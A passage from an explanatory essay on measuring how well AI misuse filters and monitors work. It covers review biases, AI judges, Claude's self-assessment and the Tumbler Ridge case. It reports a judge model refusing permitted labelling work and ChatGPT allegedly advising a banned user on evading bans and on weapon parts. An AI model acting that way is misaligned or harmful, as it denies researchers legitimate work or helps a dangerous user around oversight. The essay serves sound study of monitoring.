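Comparing cases just above and below the threshold would need a lot of traffic. The Facebook study's seven-day comparison included over 160,000 first-time offenders near the deletion threshold. A service with 2,000 flags a month, spread evenly over scores from 0.5 to 1, would block about 200 drafts within 0.05 of the threshold. That is enough to detect a large change in how often users retry, but not a change in how many get hurt.

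A streaming filter stops a draft the first time its score passes the threshold, so a draft that would have reached 0.95 may be recorded at 0.52. The blocked drafts near the threshold therefore include some very harmful ones and no longer resemble the drafts just below it. Comparing the two groups works properly only if the filter scores each finished draft once, or if the operator has the model complete the blocked drafts offline and scores them again.

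Under the threshold design, users receive only what the service would have delivered anyway, so an operator can defend it for harms of any severity. But it measures the filter's effect only on borderline drafts. Clear instructions for making a nerve agent should score close to 1, and the operator would have no similar delivered draft for comparison.

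## What goes wrong when flagged answers are reviewed afterwards?

The estimates so far depend on judges reading a representative sample of answers and making only mistakes that the operator can measure and correct. In practice, operators often show judges an unrepresentative sample and tell them too much about some drafts and too little about others. The errors are also often mostly in the same direction, so they don't cancel out when judges read more answers.

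### Reading only what the filter flagged

If doctors give a reliable but unpleasant test only to patients whose quick test was positive, they never find the sick patients whom the quick test missed, so the quick test seems to catch nearly every sick patient. Medical researchers call this common mistake verification bias.

The filter in the worked estimate flagged 600 harmful drafts and missed 200, a recall of 75%. An operator who reads only flagged drafts will find the 600 but none of the misses, and may conclude that the filter catches everything. Users' complaints hardly help, because people who wanted a harmful answer have no reason to complain about getting it. If users report 10 of the 200 misses, the operator knows of 610 harmful drafts and calculates a recall of 98%.

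Snowflake's *Beyond the Prompt* describes a thorough review of this limited kind. Snowflake, a data-storage company, built a detector for people misusing AI agents and tested it on internal data. Of 610 flagged sessions, its reviewers confirmed 21 as dangerous and found that 561 were authorised engineering or security work. They listed 2 more as candidates and wanted more context for the other 26. The detector's precision was therefore between 3.4% and 8%, depending on how many of those 28 were dangerous. Snowflake rightly presents the review only as a baseline for precision.

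The remedy, as in the worked estimate, is to have judges read a random sample of unflagged answers too.

### Judges who know the filter's verdict

A judge who knows that the filter flagged a draft about cleaning products will start by looking for the danger in it. Psychologists call this pull towards a first piece of information anchoring, and it affects experts too. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years before, but described it as a pair that the FBI had notoriously matched by mistake. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match. Five people are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the experiment shows that hearing about someone else's verdict can lead experts to reverse their own.

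Knowing that an answer was flagged can also make judges too lenient. At Snowflake, 92% of the flagged sessions were authorised work, and a judge who has just dismissed twenty false alarms will expect the next flag to be false too.

The remedy is blind review, in which the operator hides the filter's score and category and mixes flagged drafts with unflagged ones. If the unflagged drafts were chosen at random, they would mostly be about everyday topics such as recipes and spreadsheets, and judges would soon guess which drafts the filter had flagged. The operator should therefore include some unflagged drafts that scored just below the threshold.

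*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) checked an AI classifier that sorts other models' replies. Two reviewers labelled a sample of 60 replies without seeing the classifier's labels. The classifier agreed with them 96% of the time on replies that took a clear position. The check was small, and one reviewer was an AI assistant. The human reviewer, who wrote the paper, labelled only 20 replies.

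An operator can also measure anchoring by telling a random half of its judges which drafts the filter flagged. If those judges call 36% of the flagged drafts harmful and the rest call 30% harmful, knowing about the flag added 6 percentage points. Over 2,000 flags, the operator would count 120 too many interceptions.

### Missing text and missing records

A streaming filter often stops a draft after its first few sentences, so judges can't tell whether the rest would have warned about a danger or given instructions for causing it. If they label all such fragments harmless, the filter appears to prevent no harm, and if they label them all harmful, it appears to prevent more than it does.

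Judges can also lose text at a later stage. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to label answers as complying, refusing or deflecting, but cut each answer off after 6,000 characters, or about a thousand words. An answer that became harmful after that point could have passed as safe. Opus 5 also declined to label some answers, even though the researchers told it that the text already existed and that refusing to label it would prevent no harm. The researchers gave those answers to an older model, Opus 4.8, and labelled by hand any that still had no label. The answers a judge refuses to label are probably among the most harmful, so dropping them would make the models look safer.

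Sometimes reviewers have the full text but not the context they need to judge it. Most of Snowflake's false alarms came from ordinary work that resembled an attack, such as checking permissions or reviewing security. Neither the technique an agent used nor the detector's confidence was a good guide to whether the work was legitimate. The reviewers had to look at the original request and evidence that someone had authorised the work.

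A missing record is worse because it may go unnoticed. In Anthropic's contractor incident, a setting turned off logging of the classifiers' verdicts for eleven months. Snowflake guards against a smaller version of this problem by recording crashes and garbled verdicts as failures, so they can't be mistaken for findings that a session was harmless.

As soon as a filter blocks a draft, the operator should save the request, the draft, the score, the filter's version and the replacement together. The operator should also let judges answer "can't tell". The classifier in *A Calibrated Instrument* didn't have that option, so when a model misunderstood a question, the classifier still put the model's reply into one of the standard categories. The operator can publish two results, one counting the drafts judges couldn't decide on as harmless and the other counting them as harmful.

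### Rare cases that judges overlook

People are worse at spotting things they seldom see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

Harmful answers can be much rarer than that. In the worked estimate, only 2 of the 10,000 unflagged answers in the sample were harmful. If judges overlooked 30% of such answers, the operator would on average estimate 140 misses in the month instead of 200. Reading text differs from searching pictures, so the true share overlooked could be higher or lower. Blind review may make this problem worse, because mixing in harmless drafts makes the harmful ones rarer.

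The operator can estimate how many harmful answers judges miss by hiding known harmful ones among the answers they review. If judges find 14 of 20 planted answers, they are missing about 30%, so the operator can divide the number of real harmful answers they found by 0.7 to estimate the total. This works only if the planted answers are as hard to spot as the real ones. Telling judges afterwards which planted answers they missed may also keep them alert.

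People can't do the first search for the rarest events themselves. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes how the company looked for cybersecurity tests in which its models had reached the open internet, and found four. Reading all 481 million transcripts at one a minute would take a person about 4,000 working years. A program has to narrow the search first, so human reviewers never see the cases it misses.

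### Judges who read the same policy differently

Two careful judges can disagree about the draft on cleaning products, because a word in the policy such as "meaningfully" can be interpreted in different ways. The same judge may also decide differently a month later.

The simplest measure of consistency, the share of answers on which two judges agree, is misleading when harm is rare. Suppose two judges read 1,000 answers. Each calls 20 harmful, but they agree on only 10 of those. They still agree on 98% of all the answers, because nearly everything is obviously harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

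κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both judges picked their 20 answers at random, they would agree on about 96.1% of the 1,000. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.961) / (1 − 0.961), or about 0.49, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Agreement between an AI classifier and a human reviewer depends heavily on how clear the categories are, as *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) found with two classifiers. One of the researchers labelled 194 conversations without seeing the AI's labels. The first classifier, which sorted conversations into work, coursework and personal use, matched 88% of the researcher's labels, with a kappa of 0.82. The second had a vaguer category called "Expressing". It found 78% of the conversations the researcher had labelled "Expressing", but the researcher had given that label to only 35% of the conversations the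 classifier put in the category. This happened because people also disclose things about themselves while asking for advice or help with a task.

The figures don't predict how well safety judges would agree with each other, because they come from comparing a model with one person on labels that weren't about safety. The researchers had also dropped ambiguous conversations beforehand. An operator who did the same with flagged drafts would discard the ones that matter most, since many flags fall on borderline text.

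It is better to have several judges read the same drafts, discuss the disputed ones and add examples to the policy. The operator can also show how much the estimate depends on the disputed drafts. Suppose judges read 400 of the 2,000 flagged drafts, agree that 90 are harmful, and can't agree on another 70. The filter would then have intercepted about 450 harmful drafts by a strict definition of harm and about 800 by a broad one. That range is wider than the interval of 514 to 693 from sampling error alone, and reading more drafts wouldn't narrow it.

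### AI judges with the filter's blind spots

Even a well-chosen random sample gives a misleading estimate if the judge can't recognise the harm in it. Suppose 150 of the filter's 200 misses describe dangerous chemicals under harmless code names. An AI judge trained on similar data may miss those 150 for the same reason. It would then find only the other 50, and the filter's recall would appear to be 92% instead of 75%. The two models would agree almost perfectly, which could easily be mistaken for confirmation that the filter works well.

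*A Calibrated Instrument* reduced this risk by using a judge from a different model family than the models it tested. The judge and the tested models may still make some of the same errors, because developers train many models on similar text, so people also need to label a sample. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* says the company uses its own models to grade Claude's answers in safety tests, with human review as an additional check.

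Disclosing a reviewer's ties to the company being reviewed gives readers fair warning, but it doesn't make the review independent. The Next Web reported that when Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to look for omissions and misrepresentations in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the model began by pointing out that it was a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's own assessment.

### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

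Since June 2026, Anthropic has used each model to judge its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes the system. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

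Users don't see these assessments. According to Business Today, the system runs on a large part of Claude's traffic and is available on every model released since Fable 5. It doesn't block answers itself, so Anthropic still relies on its real-time filters to do that.

Self-assessment needs little computation because the model has already processed the conversation and the results are still in memory. Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড* reports that each check uses ten extra tokens and that the checks account for less than 2% of total computation, compared with about 24% for an earlier Anthropic safeguard.

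Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Fable 5 with a stronger classifier, a model they instructed to look for harm. Self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations the classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

The 78% is the share of the stronger classifier's flags that self-assessment also flagged. Self-assessment's recall could be higher or lower, because the stronger classifier makes mistakes too. For example, the stronger classifier might flag 1,000 conversations, of which 700 are harmful, and miss another 300 harmful ones. Self-assessment would then flag 780 of the 1,000. At worst, those 780 include all 300 false alarms and only 480 harmful conversations, and self-assessment also misses the 300 harmful ones that the stronger classifier missed, so its recall is 48%. At best, the 780 include all 700 harmful conversations,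 and self-assessment also catches the 300 missed ones, so its recall is 100%. Both extremes are unlikely.

Because harmful conversations are rare, even a 1% false-positive rate would produce far more false flags than correct ones. Few companies could have people read every flagged conversation, so the priority score largely determines which ones get read. Seeing that score and Claude's explanation before reading the conversation may also anchor reviewers' judgment.

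The best evidence that the stronger classifier's labels can't be treated as ground truth is the misuse that self-assessment found by itself. Zhang and colleagues report that it has "revealed large-scale misuse not identified by other methods". For example, Prothom Alo reports that in August alone, the system detected more than 100,000 incidents involving child sexual abuse that were linked to a single customer, and that Anthropic reported them to the authorities. These incidents probably had a lot in common, so they are closer to one important discovery than to 100,000 independent ones. We also can't tell from them what share of all misuse the system catches.

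O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that a jailbreak that fooled Claude into answering may also fool it into approving the conversation. A separate classifier may understand less of the context, but it hasn't already been fooled by the jailbreak.

Some evidence supports Anthropic's position. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that earlier models often answered requests that they correctly identified as harmful, up to 30% of the time for Claude 3.7 and more than half the time for Mistral Large. So a model can answer a request and still classify it as harmful when asked. But if an attacker has passed off a harmful request as help for a novelist, the model may misjudge it again when asked. Anthropic accepts that the system may miss users who try to evade it. O'Shei's recommendation to keep separate controls alongside self-assessment seems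 right.

### Retraining on reviewed flags

Developers often train the next version of a filter on judges' verdicts. If the judges have read only flagged drafts, the new version gets better at telling correct flags from false alarms, but it learns nothing from the harmful drafts that the earlier version missed.

Retraining can look like a success even when the filter misses more harmful drafts than before. Suppose the retrained filter flags 1,000 drafts instead of 2,000, and 590 of them are harmful. Its precision has nearly doubled, from 30% to 59%, but it now misses 210 harmful drafts instead of 200. After several rounds, the filter may be excellent at catching last year's attacks but miss the new ones that attackers have switched to.

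Hash matching is the most extreme case, because it can find only what people have already found. It compares the digital fingerprints of uploaded files with those of known child-abuse images. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), hash matching produced 12,614 of the company's 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such material, from January to June 2026. A classifier that looks for previously unknown material produced 2,018. These figures cover what users upload, not what Claude writes. We can't tell from them how much new material there was, and an operator that trained only on the hash matches would never find out.

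Training data therefore needs to include missed harmful answers found in other ways, such as through random samples, red-teaming and detectors that work differently. Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. Prothom Alo reports that researchers tested whether self-assessment could recognise unfamiliar threats by removing some kinds of fraud and cyberattack from its training examples. Claude still caught 90% of them. This is encouraging, but large language models also learn about fraud from other text, so a truly new kind of harm could be harder to recognise.

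### Successful appeals

Users sometimes challenge a decision, which can reveal errors that internal reviewers missed. In January 2026, Anthropic reported 52,000 appeals against account bans and 1,700 overturned bans for the second half of 2025. The numbers for the next half-year were far higher.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
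| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned, as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned, as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Neither percentage tells us what share of all bans were wrong. Dividing 1,700 by all 1.45 million bans assumes that every ban without an appeal was correct, but more than 96% of banned users didn't appeal, and some of them may have been innocent and given up. Applying the 3.3% to all bans gives about 47,000 wrongful ones, but assumes that users who appeal are typical. People with a good case may be more likely to appeal, while spammers with many accounts may open new ones instead.

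The appeal reviewers can be wrong too, and they know that a colleague or a classifier has already banned the account. Some appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period. The threefold rise in the share of successful appeals could mean that Anthropic banned more people by mistake, reviewed appeals more generously or started banning different kinds of accounts. To estimate the error rate, the company would have to review a random sample of all bans, including those nobody contested.

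Account bans are different from blocked answers, because Anthropic bans accounts for many reasons, such as using Claude from an unsupported region. Appeals also can't reveal harmful answers that the system failed to block, because users don't appeal when they get the answer they wanted.

### Privacy, deletion and the strain on judges

Careful review requires keeping people's conversations and letting strangers read them. Many users would object to that, and some companies can't allow it. Business Today notes that Anthropic may retain conversations that self-assessment has flagged. If an operator keeps flagged conversations longer than the rest, it introduces verification bias, because it can't check the deleted conversations for harmful answers that were missed. It can avoid this by having judges label a small random sample of conversations before the deletion date.

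In *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi describes a different arrangement that Anthropic has tried for businesses. Since November 23, 2026, eligible customers have been able to store their conversations on systems they control. Anthropic's software looks for suspicious patterns across many requests and opens a case when it finds one. The customer's security team reads the flagged transcripts and reports back. Anthropic sees only information about the case, not the prompts or answers.

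Having the customer's own team review flagged answers protects confidential data, and that team probably knows better than Anthropic whether an employee had permission to probe a server. But Anthropic can't check the verdicts. A company may be slow to conclude that its own staff misused an AI model, and different companies may define misuse differently, so combining their verdicts wouldn't give a reliable precision figure.

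Reviewing is also hard on the judges. Some spend their days reading descriptions of child abuse or suicide, and exhausted or upset judges make more mistakes and are more likely to leave. Sampling greatly reduces how much they have to read, because a random 400 out of 100,000 similar incidents are enough to estimate, to within about 5 percentage points, what share the system labelled correctly. An AI judge can take over more of the reading, but it has the blind spots described above. Mixing in harmless drafts, as blind review requires, also gives judges some relief.

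### When the review comes too late or changes little

A correct verdict prevents no harm if nobody acts on it in time. If a filter produces 2,000 flags a month and the judges can read 1,500, the backlog after six months is 3,000 drafts, and a new flag waits two months for review. Reading the most urgent cases first helps if the priority score is good.

In the best-known case of a flag that didn't prevent harm, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account in June 2025 for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities". On February 10, 2026, the account's owner, an 18-year-old, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny* reports that she killed her mother and sibling at home before shooting an educator and five students.

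Automated tools and human investigators had both worked on the case. According to UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting, about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw signs of real-world violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to warn the police, but the leaders decided against it. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI made this decision because the activity didn't indicate "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company added that unannounced police visits can be distressing and that reporting users raises privacy concerns.

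The ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT. Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that OpenAI discovered a second account only after the police had named her. In the company's records, the June ban would have looked like a closed case, and an operator that counted banned accounts as harm prevented would have included it.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI promised to get better at detecting people who evade bans, prioritize the highest-risk offenders, strengthen its rules on contacting the police and set up a direct contact with Canadian law enforcement. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 for failing to warn the police, and alleges in the lawsuit that the promised reforms never came, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

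Reports about the chats have added to the criticism. Mark Follman obtained some of the chats for Mother Jones and wrote about them again in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (2026). According to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), ChatGPT gave her tips on avoiding another ban. It also allegedly advised her on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). If the reports are accurate, OpenAI's safeguards failed twice, because nobody acted on the flag beyond the ban and harmful answers still got through. Canada's government said the findings raised "serious questions" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

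It is much less clear that a call to the police in June would have prevented the attack. The Straits Times reports that the police already knew about her mental health problems and had once removed guns from her home, though the guns were later returned. Everyone who now judges OpenAI's decision knows about the attack, and this strongly biases their judgment. In a fair test of the policy, people who didn't know the outcomes would review her case alongside those of other users OpenAI banned for violent content, and try to pick out the dangerous ones.

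Still, "imminent" was a poor standard for someone who might act months later. OpenAI could have watched for her return without involving the police. Lowering the threshold for reports also has drawbacks. If one in 1,000 users banned for violent content went on to attack somebody, reporting them all would send the police to 999 others. Tracy Vaillancourt, a professor who studies youth violence, called the decision "a missed opportunity", while the human rights lawyer Cynthia Khoo warned against turning AI companies into a private surveillance wing of the police. In September 2026 Anthropic did report a customer's messages to the police, and Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* says the woman, from Florida, now faces up to 15 years in prison on a charge of making written threats.
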